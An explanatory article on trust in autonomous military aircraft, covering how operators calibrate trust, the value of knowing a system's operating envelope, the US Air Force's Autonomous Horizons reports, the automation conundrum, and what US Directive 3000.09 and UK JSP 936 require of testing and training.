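# Trustworthy autonomy in military aircraft: operator understanding and system complexity

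## What it means to trust an autonomous aircraft

An autonomous aircraft is one whose software can carry out part of a mission without a person directing each step. The term covers uncrewed aircraft and crewed ones in which software controls a function such as navigation or collision avoidance. Autopilots have held aircraft on course for about a century, and flight management computers steer airliners along their routes every day. Air forces are now developing software that selects its own routes and manoeuvres. The US Air Force intends to fly uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, alongside its crewed fighters.

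Someone still has to decide which tasks to leave to the software and which to keep. Researchers who study that decision, many of them in test engineering or human factors (the study of how people work with machines), treat it largely as a question of trust. They use "trust" and a few related words in narrower senses than people do in everyday speech.

### Automation and autonomy

Automation is software that performs actions its designers specified in advance, for situations they foresaw. Examples are an autopilot that holds an altitude and a flight management computer that steers through a list of waypoints. Autonomy is the ability to pursue a goal by choosing actions in situations the designers did not entirely foresee. An uncrewed aircraft ordered to watch a stretch of coast has some autonomy if its software can find a new route around a storm and continue the mission when jamming cuts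 the radio link. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) defines the terms similarly and treats autonomy as a matter of degree, so one aircraft can have a good deal of autonomy in navigation and none in the use of weapons.

*The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two qualities in autonomy. Self-sufficiency is the ability to manage without help, and self-directedness is freedom from outside control. A machine can have much of one and little of the other. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system is highly self-directed, because it takes the controls from the pilot when a crash is imminent. Yet its response is a simple roll to wings level and a 5g pull, and it uses no machine learning, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023). It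 is automation with unusual authority, although the U.S. Air Force lists it as full autonomy over one function. NASA's early Mars rovers had the opposite imbalance. They could do a fair amount alone, but NASA had a large team of engineers direct them closely because it worried about the cost of failure.

### Trust and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, a person or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may or may not follow from trust. A pilot can trust an autopilot and still fly by hand, for instance because there is no time to engage it.

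A system's trustworthiness is how well it actually performs a given task in given conditions. Lee and See mention an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. Their trust was high even though the autopilot's trustworthiness in that situation was very low.

Those pilots over-trusted the autopilot. Under-trust is the opposite, and its harm is harder to see because a system that would have done the job well goes unused. Hobbs and Li cite a pilot in a study of automatic ground collision avoidance who thought that one mistake would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, though one mistake may be weak evidence of how reliable a system is overall. Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is for the task and situation at hand.

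Engineers sometimes speak of building trust into a machine. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) found in *Trusted Partners* that US defence research leaned towards this approach, for example by improving transparency, meaning how well the interface shows the system's state, reasons, plans and confidence. They considered such features necessary but not sufficient. Tate (2021) goes further, arguing in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* that design and testing alone cannot produce any important kind of trust. The two positions differ less than they seem to. A designer can make an aircraft trustworthy and easy to understand, but whether its crew trusts it to the right extent also depends on training and time spent with it.

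Tate's definition adds that a system is trustworthy only to the extent that the people who work with it will dependably use it correctly, a condition that engineers could easily overlook. A car that drives itself for hours and then needs sudden, decisive action from a bored occupant fails this condition, however well it drives. Human factors researchers describe such an occupant as "out of the loop", meaning that the person has lost track of the automated system and is slow to notice and correct its failures.

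### Why trust needs a task and a situation

The trustworthiness of any aircraft varies with its circumstances. Bradshaw and colleagues observe that software can perform superbly without supervision in circumstances that suit it, but fail badly when the context changes. A system's operating envelope is the range of conditions engineers designed and tested it for. Performance can also differ between the software's modes. In each mode the software follows a particular set of rules, so the same input can have different effects in different modes.

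Trust has to be specific to be accurate. Lee and See describe two kinds of specificity. Functional specificity means that a person's trust differs between functions and modes, as when a pilot trusts an aircraft's altitude hold but doubts its automatic landing. Temporal specificity means that trust changes with the moment and the conditions, as when a pilot trusts the automatic landing on a calm day but takes over in a strong crosswind. Lee and See also use the term resolution for how finely trust tracks capability. Someone whose confidence barely changes when a system goes from excellent to poor has low resolution, even if that confidence is about right on average.

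### Who has to understand what

What a person needs to know for calibrated trust depends on the decision they have to make. Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, list separate needs for designers, testers and users, and Tate separates the needs of commanders from those of operators. Together, their accounts give roughly this division.

| Person | Decision | What that person has to know |
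|---|---|---|
| Designer | How to build the system | Which code and which sensor inputs produce each behaviour; how accurate the sensors are across the specified conditions |
| Certifier | Whether the aircraft may fly, and within what restrictions | Whether the evidence supports the claim that the system will behave as intended, including when parts of it fail |
| Commander | Whether to use it on this mission | In which contexts the evidence justifies confidence, and how much confidence the risk demands |
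| Pilot or remote operator | Whether to hand over this task now, and when to take it back | What the system will do next, how its abilities change with the surroundings, and when a transfer of control is safe |

The certifier has the hardest claim to support. Nobody can test every combination of failures, so testers of critical software usually check each component in isolation, under strict coding rules, then use integrated tests to show how the components interact. Lyons and colleagues note that civil certification relies heavily on the human pilot for situations that remain untested.

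Costello (2020), in a doctoral dissertation, describes a similar arrangement in naval aviation. Certification officials make an engineering judgement that an aircraft is safe for its mission when flown by a qualified pilot. The commanding officer who designates a pilot as fully qualified trusts that pilot's decisions in abnormal conditions. Autonomy upsets this division of labour because there may be no pilot in the loop to take responsibility. If there isn't one, the officials who clear the aircraft have to answer for the software's decisions as well as the airframe.

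Distance makes the operator's job harder because a remote operator has only the information the data link carries, while a pilot on board can see cloud and feel turbulence directly. Lyons and colleagues therefore stress shared awareness of the surroundings when the operator and the machine are in different places.

### Three kinds of understanding

People who say operators must "understand" an autonomous aircraft may mean that operators should know how its software works, be able to predict what it will do, or know the conditions in which it stops working. An operator can have any one of these kinds of understanding without the others.

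Knowing how the software works means knowing the sensors, calculations and rules it uses. Hobbs and Li use the standard terms "white box" for a system whose inner workings people fully know and "black box" for one they can view only through its inputs and outputs. Neural networks don't fit neatly into either category. An engineer can read every number inside one, but the numbers combine in such a complex way that the network is in effect a black box to its user.

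*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) treats predictability and understandability as distinct properties of military AI. A pilot can foresee the F-16's recovery manoeuvre without having seen its code, while an engineer with a complete listing of a neural network often cannot say what it will do with an untried input without running it. Much of what operators need day to day is the ability to predict. Konaev and colleagues give the example of a soldier driving one truck in a partly uncrewed convoy, who needs to know what the system will do if it meets an obstacle.

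To know where the software stops working, an operator must know the limits of its operating envelope and recognise them in the middle of a mission. An operator can be good at predicting what the software will do without knowing those limits. Anyone can say what a household thermostat will do when the room cools, but an owner could use one for years without learning at what temperature it would fail. Bradshaw and colleagues remark that such a thermostat was never meant for the outdoor cold of Antarctica.

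Bansal and colleagues, in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), represent a user's knowledge of a machine's limits as a function *m*: *x* → {T, F}, which returns T if the user trusts the machine to handle input *x* correctly and F if not. A user whose function matched the machine's actual performance on every input could get the best possible result from the partnership. Real users build the function from limited experience, and it always contains errors.

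Some experiments suggest that people use software better when they know where it fails. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), researchers planted failures in software that fought simulated battles. One version stopped attacking whenever an enemy stood in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood such a rule made better choices about when to use the software, and they could also prevent the failure by luring enemies out of the quadrant. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), researchers told people how a model performed on particular groups of cases. Across 225 participants and three domains, this helped people correct the model's failures and rely on it where it was more accurate than they were. Neither study took place in a cockpit, and the limits of a real aircraft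 are seldom as easy to describe as the planted failure.

### What knowing the limits is worth

An invented example shows how much can depend on this knowledge. Suppose that an uncrewed aircraft has the job of finding and tracking vehicles. It succeeds in 98% of tasks inside its operating envelope and in 50% of tasks outside it, and 80% of the tasks fall inside. A human operator who does the work by hand succeeds in 85% of tasks of either kind. (A failure here is a lost track and not a crash. For catastrophic faults in civil avionics, Hobbs and Li give a required rate on the order of one in a billion.)

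An operator who never delegates succeeds in 85% of tasks. One who always delegates succeeds in 88.4%, because the aircraft succeeds in 98% of the tasks inside its envelope, which make up 80% of the total, and in 50% of the rest (0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.884). The 88.4% is the aircraft's overall success rate, but its chance of success on any single task is either 98% or 50%.

If the operator delegates only inside the envelope, the aircraft still contributes 78.4% and the human, who handles the rest, contributes 0.20 × 0.85 = 17.0%, for a total of 95.4%. The 7-point gain comes entirely from knowing where the envelope ends, since neither the aircraft nor the human has become better at the work. Making the aircraft flawless inside its envelope would add only 1.6 points for an operator who always delegates.

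An operator will rarely spot every case outside the envelope. This example assumes the operator recognises 60% of them and never mistakes an inside case for an outside one. Outside cases are 20% of all tasks, so the operator takes 12% and unknowingly leaves 8% to the aircraft. The operator's share yields 0.12 × 0.85 = 10.2% and the aircraft's yields 0.08 × 0.50 = 4.0%. Adding the 78.4% from inside the envelope gives 92.6%.

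The assumption of no false alarms is optimistic. Each inside task that the operator takes back has its chance of success reduced from 98% to 85%. If the same operator also took back 40% of the inside tasks, the overall success rate would fall by 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.13, or about 4.2 points, to 88.4%, no better than delegating everything. The 85% figure may also be too high, since a person who takes over a task halfway, after a long spell of watching, may do worse.

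*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a laboratory study in which researchers cut an AI adviser's accuracy from 100% to 60% in one phase. Information about the surrounding conditions helped participants judge when to follow the adviser and when to overrule it.

By the same arithmetic, an upgrade can lower the team's success rate. Suppose new software raises the aircraft's success outside the envelope from 50% to 60%, but makes its behaviour so varied that the operator now recognises only 30% of the outside cases. The operator then takes 6% of all tasks, which adds 5.1 percentage points to the success rate, and the aircraft keeps 14%, which adds 8.4. Including tasks inside the envelope, the total is 91.9%, slightly below the 92.6% with the less capable aircraft. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* suggests that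 this can happen in practice and that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make for a better team, though good explanations could let people work well with the more capable kind.

Tate compares machine learning today with the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could support. More capable systems are usually more complex, and the more complex an aircraft becomes, the harder it is for anyone, including its designers, to know its limits.

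## The US Air Force argument that crews must know the limits

In 2010 Werner Dahm, then chief scientist of the US Air Force, told a conference that highly adaptable and autonomous systems could greatly increase the service's capabilities and save staff and money. He warned that the Air Force could not yet verify and validate such systems, which means checking that a system meets its specification and that the specification suits the task. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported his view that the service would have to find new ways of "certifying and establishing trust in autonomy". When the magazine asked where he would spend extra research money, Dahm named this problem.

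In *Autonomous Horizons*, the U.S. Air Force report of June 2015, Mica Endsley asked what people using autonomous systems would need to know, whereas Dahm had asked how officials could certify them. Endsley, a human factors researcher who became Air Force chief scientist after Dahm, took her definition of automation from a 2012 study of autonomy by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon. Her report gives the views of the chief scientist's office, which advises the Air Force but does not decide its policy.

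### Why more capable aircraft become harder to know

Endsley begins with the brittleness of automation, most of which works well in the situations its designers foresaw but needs a person for everything else. Designers can reduce this brittleness by building systems that cover more situations, but the U.S. Air Force report warns that this makes hardware and software more complex. More complex hardware can fail in more ways, and more complex software has more bugs and security weaknesses. In war, an enemy will also create situations that the designers never considered.

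Complexity makes it harder for airmen to understand why an aircraft did something and to predict what it will do next. Designers can compensate by adding communications links that let a person intervene, but an enemy can attack those links. This is a particular problem for uncrewed aircraft, because jamming could cut off the operator when intervention is most needed.

The argument also assumes that no system in the foreseeable future will cope with every mission, environment and adversary. Endsley concludes that most or all Air Force operations will need both people and autonomy. The assumption is a forecast from 2015, and better software could weaken it. Endsley also argues that people will be needed however good the technology becomes, because someone has to set the aircraft's goals, judge whether it has achieved them and coordinate it with other forces. The commander of a flawless aircraft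 would still need to know what it could do, but would not need to know when to intervene.

Airmen therefore need calibrated trust, which the report calls informed trust, to know when to step in. This is hard to acquire because people lose trust quickly after a failure and regain it slowly, and because their reliance also depends on their workload, the time available and their confidence in their own skill. Airmen also used to judge information, tools and teammates separately, but an autonomous aircraft may be all three at once, since it can collect information, process it and act on it.

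Complex software can still be predictable to a pilot. The F-35 fighter had more than eight million lines of code in 2015, yet a pilot can fly it without knowing most of them. Complexity troubles a pilot when it shows in the aircraft's behaviour, such as an exception to a rule or a response that depends on something the display does not show. Software can grow a great deal while the aircraft's behaviour stays simple. Software that handles more situations might even leave the pilot with fewer exceptions to remember.

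The argument is stronger when the added capability comes as new modes, which have made aircraft harder for their crews to understand. Designers have often extended automation by adding a mode for each new situation or operator preference. Researchers have found that even highly trained pilots did not fully understand all the modes of their navigation and guidance systems.

Complexity also makes testing harder. Twenty independent on-off settings have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, and each further setting doubles the number. Endsley writes that autonomy software has too many states and combinations of states to test exhaustively, and that its boundary conditions will be difficult to find. Instructors cannot teach crews the limits of the operating envelope if testers cannot identify them.

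With machine learning, designers no longer have to foresee every condition and specify a response, but often even the developers do not fully understand how the resulting system will behave. If the software keeps learning in service, two aircraft of the same type may behave differently, so a pilot's experience with one could be misleading about the other. If engineers freeze the software after training, it may be as brittle as older software.

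### What the operator has to be able to answer

The U.S. Air Force report lists five questions that airmen must be able to answer to oversee an autonomous system and decide when to intervene:

- How much confidence should they place in it?
- Is it working properly?
- Is it getting good data?
- Is it inside the envelope of situations its programmers prepared it for?
- Will its actions meet the operational goals?

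Each question has to be answered separately, because an aircraft with a faulty sensor may be well inside its envelope and still act on bad data. An aircraft whose sensors and software work correctly may also be pursuing the wrong goal. In Endsley's example, the software continues the landing after the pilot has decided to abandon the approach.

The answers depend on situation awareness, which Endsley divides into three levels: perceiving what is present, comprehending what it means for the task, and projecting what will happen next. A display full of raw readings supports only the first level. The pilot and the aircraft may interpret the same data differently, so Endsley wants each to have access to the other's interpretation and forecast as well.

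Decades of research on automation suggest that operators will often struggle with these questions. Displays have left out information that operators needed or given them little feedback. People are poor at monitoring for long periods, and their vigilance can decline after as little as half an hour. Someone who watches a system also processes information more passively than someone who controls it. A pilot who mistakes the current mode can pay close attention, read every instrument correctly and still expect the wrong manoeuvre.

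### What the aircraft has to be capable of

Because of these difficulties, the U.S. Air Force report sets demanding requirements for future aircraft, including robustness, the ability to sense, interpret and handle a wide range of conditions. When a system is brittle, the airman has to take over the difficult cases, often without knowing what the software has been doing. But a robust aircraft has to handle more situations, which is what made these systems complex in the first place.

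Endsley recommends that designers improve the ordinary interface first, then automate only where necessary and at the lowest level that meets the mission's needs. She encourages software that combines information or carries out routine tasks, but is more cautious about software that generates options and makes decisions, because it is more complex and harder for airmen to understand.

The aircraft also has to be transparent, with displays that show its goals, assumptions, plans and confidence. It should have few modes, and the current one should be impossible to overlook. Its logic and terminology should be consistent across functions. Endsley also advises against letting operators queue many tasks in advance, because this takes them further out of the loop.

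Traceable reasoning means an airman can find out how the software reached a decision. The report calls for concise explanations in words or pictures but warns against lifelike faces and gestures. A fluent conversational interface could lead people to believe the system has abilities it lacks, and they may be slow to trust it again after it disappoints them.

Self-health assessment is the requirement that most directly addresses the envelope question. The aircraft would monitor whether its data was stale or unreliable, whether its communications were sound and whether the present situation violated the assumptions behind its design. This could warn the operator that the aircraft had reached a limit, provided the designers had identified the relevant assumption and given the software a way to check it. Operators cannot rely on such a monitor to catch problems that nobody considered, and it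 adds more software to the aircraft.

Control must also pass easily between the airman and the aircraft, which the report calls flexible autonomy. The level of autonomy can change during a mission, from manual control, through advice and supervised operation, to full autonomy. Airmen would normally choose the level according to how far they trust the system in that situation, whether they can check its work as it happens, how much harm a mistake could do, how badly they need the autonomy and how easy the system is to work with. The software could take control without being asked if the airman was unconscious, the link had failed or there was no time for a human to respond. Even then, Endsley wants its actions clearly displayed and a manual override available.

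The last requirement is joint training. Crews would practise with the autonomous system under normal conditions and outside its envelope, including unusual events and tasks it does badly. They would learn its limits and the behaviour that may signal it is approaching them. But instructors can rehearse only the failures they know about, so training depends on how well testers have explored the limits beforehand.

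### Transparency against optimal decisions

Some of these requirements compete. The U.S. Air Force report acknowledges that software built from simple logical rules is easy to explain but likely to be slow and brittle. A deep neural network may be fast and adaptive but offer little explanation of its conclusions. Endsley asks designers to weigh transparency against optimality explicitly, but she gives no method. A few lines later she requires the system to explain its reasoning, which restricts that trade-off.

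Engineers can try to extract approximate rules from a network after training it. According to the report, these rules may not cover everything the system could do. This is a serious weakness near the edge of the envelope, where a rule that describes the network's usual behaviour could fail in the rare case the operator needed it for.

The right balance between transparency and performance depends partly on whether anyone can act on an explanation. If an aircraft has two seconds to avoid a missile, nobody will have time to read one, so a faster but less transparent system may be worth having. When a commander has ten minutes to choose between routes, a slightly worse plan that the commander can check may be better than the optimal one. Engineers can also limit the damage from opaque software by using run time assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor overrides a complex controller that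 is about to break a safety limit. Experiments are needed to show whether more transparent displays help operators.

Greg Zacharias, who followed Endsley as chief scientist, continued this work in the second volume of *Autonomous Horizons*, which the U.S. Air Force published in 2019. Its chapter on trust covers transparency, situation awareness, the integration of people with systems, and joint training. Endsley had reserved verification and validation for a third volume, but Zacharias included an appendix on testing autonomous systems. In 2021 a National Academies committee chaired by Endsley produced a report on human-AI teaming.

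### The automation conundrum

The 2015 report calls for aircraft that rarely need help and people who are ready to provide it. Having both is difficult, a problem Endsley later called the automation conundrum. As designers add autonomy to a system and make it more reliable and robust, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when needed.

Onnasch and colleagues tested a closely related idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They divided tasks into four successive stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted automation as greater if it did more of the work within a stage or extended to a later one. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so they ranked the conditions within each experiment by their significant differences,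 then calculated how closely the rankings followed the degree of automation. The result can range from −1, if one always falls as the other rises, to +1, if the two always rise together.

| Measure | Number of studies | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
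| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation usually improved performance while it worked, but left people worse at taking over when it stopped working. They found no medium level of automation that avoided this trade-off.

The evidence on situation awareness was less consistent. Five of the 11 studies found that it fell as automation increased, four found no effect and two found that it improved. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts in realistic simulations. The meta-analysis found no sign that better displays reduced the harm from a failure, but it had too few studies to conclude that they do not help. It therefore neither supports nor refutes the Air Force's case for transparency.

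The trade-off appeared much steeper when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six studies that crossed this boundary, the correlation was +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a takeover. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study-by-study results indicate that only two of the six studies measured performance after a takeover. Still, the pattern agrees with Endsley's advice to be more cautious about software that makes decisions than about software that gathers information.

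The experiments also tested only part of the conundrum. They varied how much of the work the automation did, but Endsley's claim covers its reliability and robustness too. Greater reliability could make operators less ready to take over and still improve results overall, because they would have to take over less often.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a system succeeds in 90% of tasks when it works, and its operator rescues 70% of tasks when it fails. A more automated version succeeds in 96% when it works, but its less attentive operator rescues only 40% when it fails. If each version fails in 5% of tasks, the more automated one has the higher total success rate, at 93.2% against 89.0%. If each fails in 25%, the less automated one does better, by 85% to 82%. The two are equal when one task in six involves a failure. This calculation treats all unsuccessful tasks as equally bad. If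 a botched takeover could destroy the aircraft, the extra automation would be worthwhile only at a much lower failure rate.

Other researchers have questioned how much such experiments reveal about real systems. David Kaber, who had helped run several of them, pointed to inconsistent trends between studies and doubted that levels of automation were a useful guide for designers. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplified and extended versions of the trade-off model could address some of Kaber's concerns. Wickens was partly defending his own work, since he had co-authored the meta-analysis.

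More fundamentally, Jamieson and Skraaning hold that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable, because their behaviour emerges from the interaction of their parts. They would rather build general principles gradually from observations than predict performance in a complex system from experimental data. If they are right, the averages in the table are a poor guide to how a pilot would manage several uncrewed aircraft. Their view supports the Air Force's claim that complexity reduces predictability, but it also makes the proposed remedy harder, because crews would have to learn the limits of a system that nobody could fully predict.

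### Whether predictable behaviour is enough

The trust discussed so far is a judgement about performance. Heather Roff and David Danks, who study the ethics of autonomous weapons, think this is the wrong kind of trust for sufficiently autonomous systems. In slides for their talk *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they cite the 2015 Air Force report under the heading "How not to think about trust".

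They distinguish thin trust from thick trust. Thin trust requires only that something is predictable and reliable in familiar conditions. Soldiers trust rifles and vehicles in this way. Thick trust requires understanding why someone acts, which allows soldiers to rely on one another in situations that their training did not prepare them for.

On this account, an autonomous weapon fits neither category. It may behave in new ways even in familiar surroundings, so thin trust is hard to establish. It lacks human beliefs, desires and reasons, so soldiers may not be able to understand it as they understand one another. Roff and Danks conclude, paradoxically, that more autonomy leads to less trust, at least in weapons of the near future. They mean machines that select and attack targets without human intervention, adapt to changes in context and plan beyond an immediate goal. An uncrewed aircraft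 that only chooses its own route would pose a milder form of the problem.

In their later article *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) argue that soldiers need to understand a weapon's values, beliefs and dispositions, and that military acquisition, training and deployment give them no way to do so. This seems to conflict with the statement in the slides that such weapons lack human beliefs. One way to reconcile the two is to take "values" and "beliefs" as shorthand for the goals the software weighs and its internal picture of the situation. On this reading, the demand is close to the Air Force's call for displays of an aircraft's goals, assumptions and confidence. Its purpose is different, though, because Roff and Danks want soldiers to understand the system well enough to anticipate what it will do in situations that nobody has tested.

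The slides suggest three remedies, which might all be necessary. One soldier could specialise as the weapon's handler, as some soldiers do with military animals. The whole unit could train with the weapon from the start, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Developers and purchasers could change their procedures so that everyone involved understands the weapon and its uses. *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, a British training card produced with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, summarises the proposals as operator training, transparent design and continuous evaluation. That version leaves out the handler and looks much more like the Air Force's list.

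The philosopher Nathan Wood takes the opposite view of what users need. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) argues that soldiers can use a weapon responsibly if they can reliably predict its behaviour, including when it will fail. Explanations of its decisions may help them learn this faster, but soldiers do not have to be programmers to recognise a situation likely to cause an accident. Wood considers explanations mainly useful to designers and to the engineers who investigate unwanted behaviour, and adds that an explainable system could create a false impression of safety and make people less careful with it.

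Wood's clearest examples are simple weapons. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar emissions, and close-in defence weapons assess threats mainly by speed and heading. Most such weapons contain no AI, and their targeting rules are clear enough for users to learn. For more opaque systems, Wood also looks to military animals. A dog handler can be very good at anticipating a dog without being able to explain its brain. Wood recommends closely knit teams in which a person has learned how the system behaves, which is similar to the role of the handler in Roff and Danks's slides.

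RUSI, a British defence think tank, takes a position between the two. It defines trust in AI as expectations about behaviour that do not involve intentions or morality, which is close to thin trust. But it says reliable technology is not enough, and also calls for changes in military organisation, command structures, culture and leadership.

Wood's position is closer to Roff and Danks's than their conclusions suggest. Wood still expects the operator to know the system's limits, and Roff and Danks accept thin trust for equipment that is predictable. They disagree mainly about whether people can learn to predict an adaptive system well enough in the changing conditions of war. The answer may depend on whether the system has the autonomy to plan or the autonomy to learn, a distinction Roff and Danks draw. If an aircraft makes new plans but its software doesn't change, the crew can get better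 at anticipating it with practice, although an untried situation may still surprise them. If the software keeps learning in service, each update can make some of that experience obsolete, and the crew may not be able to tell which part.

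## Military rules on what operators must understand

The US and UK defence ministries make demands similar to Endsley's in policies their staff must follow. The US policy, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and covers autonomy in weapons. The UK policy, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), dates from 2024 and covers nearly all military uses of AI.

### Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the latest publicly known version of the directive. It binds every part of the department, including the armed services and the combatant commands. It is internal policy, not law, so the department can rewrite it. It covers armed uncrewed aircraft but excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to a jet that carried only sensors, however autonomous the jet was.

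The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets an operator has selected, so an armed jet that flew itself but attacked only what a pilot had chosen would count as semi-autonomous. The same testing, interface and training requirements apply to both kinds. Autonomous weapons usually also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions mostly for defence against incoming attacks.

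A weapon's classification depends on how the military intends to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously but are classed as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Crews of these weapons may need to know about abilities they are not supposed to use.

The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must certify that operators have trained in the system's capabilities and tactics. They must also review the training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the functioning, capabilities and limitations of the system's autonomy in realistic conditions, including enemy interference. The directive does not specify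 how deep any of this knowledge has to be.

Another clause calls for technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain. Scharre (2023), a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, noted that the department added this clause in 2023, after deep learning had created new transparency problems. The relevant personnel could be engineers, so the clause does not guarantee pilots an explanation.

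To show compliance, a service needs results from verification, validation and realistic tests against an adversary who adapts. Testers must also look for unanticipated emergent behaviour. The directive counts faulty interaction between people and machines as a possible cause of system failure, so a misleading display is a defect even when the code meets its specification.

Before an autonomous weapon is fielded, the senior officials must verify that its interface and training have been shown to support human judgement. They do not make this check for a semi-autonomous jet. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases, but the waiver clause does not mention the separate duties to test the weapon and train its crews. Outsiders can seldom tell how well these rules work. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to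 DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

The directive may soon change, if it hasn't already. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. One aim, quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how he would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgement.

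The 90 days ended on 3 September. In July, Just Security described the update as pending, and there seems to be no public report of a finished version since. Congress could limit the department's freedom to rewrite its own rules. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*), but its approval does not make them law.

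### JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is Part 1 of JSP 936. It applies to any aircraft software that counts as AI, whether or not the aircraft is armed. The ministry describes AI as machines doing tasks that normally require human intelligence. The document binds all ministry staff, from researchers to the people who use the equipment. Staff who buy AI must require suppliers to show that they are competent to deliver it.

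In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory step and "should" marks recommended practice. If a project cannot comply, staff may tailor even the compulsory steps, provided they assess and manage the added risk. The cover note describes the document as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because the ministry was still developing many of the supporting tools.

Under the compulsory principle on understanding, "relevant individuals" must appropriately understand an AI system and its outputs. Each project must identify the groups that deal with the system and work out what each group needs to know. The ministry accepts that nobody may be able to explain a particular decision by a machine-learning system, and puts more weight on tested performance. This is close to Wood's view that soldiers need reliable predictions more than explanations.

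The firmest requirement is that projects define the AI's operating envelope and communicate it to operators. Training is meant to help users calibrate their trust and to include difficult cases that force a crew to use its fallback procedures. The ministry calls such training "critical" and "essential" but does not say it "must" be provided. A separate paragraph, however, requires appropriate training and supervision until staff are competent.

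The evidence must include tests across the whole operating envelope, at its edges and in realistic unusual cases. The project must also show that the system behaves safely when the AI receives inputs from outside the envelope. Users must take part in developing and testing the system. Every year, the boards of the ministry's main organisations must send a senior civil servant a statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. Each organisation also needs a senior officer responsible for AI, and all the major ones had appointed one by the time of a 2025 ministry report covered by UK Defence Journal.

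### Aviation guidance and the European white paper

Britain's military aviation regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, has published its own advice on AI that can affect an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025). The notice is addressed to everyone the authority regulates but is not binding. The authority says on its web page *MAA regulatory notices (RN)* (2014) that such notices "do not constitute Regulatory requirements". Its binding rules are in separate Regulatory Articles.

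The Military Aviation Authority is mainly concerned with what designers and certifiers know. It wants a safety case supported by analysis, trials and continued monitoring for signs that the aircraft is less safe than expected. Like Endsley, it regards exhaustive testing as infeasible. The notice gives no advice on training aircrew, but it recommends that early machine-learning systems use models that stay fixed after training. This would help crews because what they learn about the software would remain true until the next update.

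The European Defence Agency, which helps EU member states cooperate on military equipment, has a white paper on trustworthy AI in defence with an annex on human factors. The paper is advisory and does not bind governments or manufacturers. However, a defence ministry could write the paper's recommendations into a contract, which would require the supplier to provide evidence that it had followed them.

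### A software update to an uncrewed jet

In a hypothetical case that shows what these documents require in practice, an uncrewed jet flies beside a fighter. The fighter's pilot gives the jet tasks and selects its targets. When the jet detects a missile radar, its software makes it turn away and descend. Crews have trained with the jet for a year and know to keep clear when it makes that turn.

Engineers then install a new machine-learning model. With it, the jet survives more often in simulation, partly because it sometimes flies through the gap between two radars. When it does, it may turn towards the threat and across the fighter's path. The jet's weapons, displays and controls stay the same.

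| Question | Directive 3000.09, if the jet is armed | JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|
| Must testers retest the jet? | Yes, with extra tests for any new or revised operating state as the Pentagon's test director decides | Yes, for both the old behaviour and the new |
| Must users help test the update? | No explicit rule for updates | Yes |
| Must crews retrain? | No automatic trigger, but crews must understand the system's limitations | No automatic trigger, but staff must have appropriate training until they are competent |
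| Must senior officials approve it again? | Only for an autonomous weapon whose changes take it outside the earlier approval | Possibly, if a new assessment finds enough ethical risk |

In the directive, "operating state" means the system's status at a given moment. Flying between the radars might count as a new state, and testers would then have to find out how the jet behaves in it. If the update also changed how the jet moved from one state to another, for instance by letting it break formation without the pilot's consent, the test director could order a new operational test of the whole system. JSP 936 addresses old behaviour more directly, because a model can lose skills when engineers retrain it. Testers would have to check that the jet still handled a single radar as well as before.

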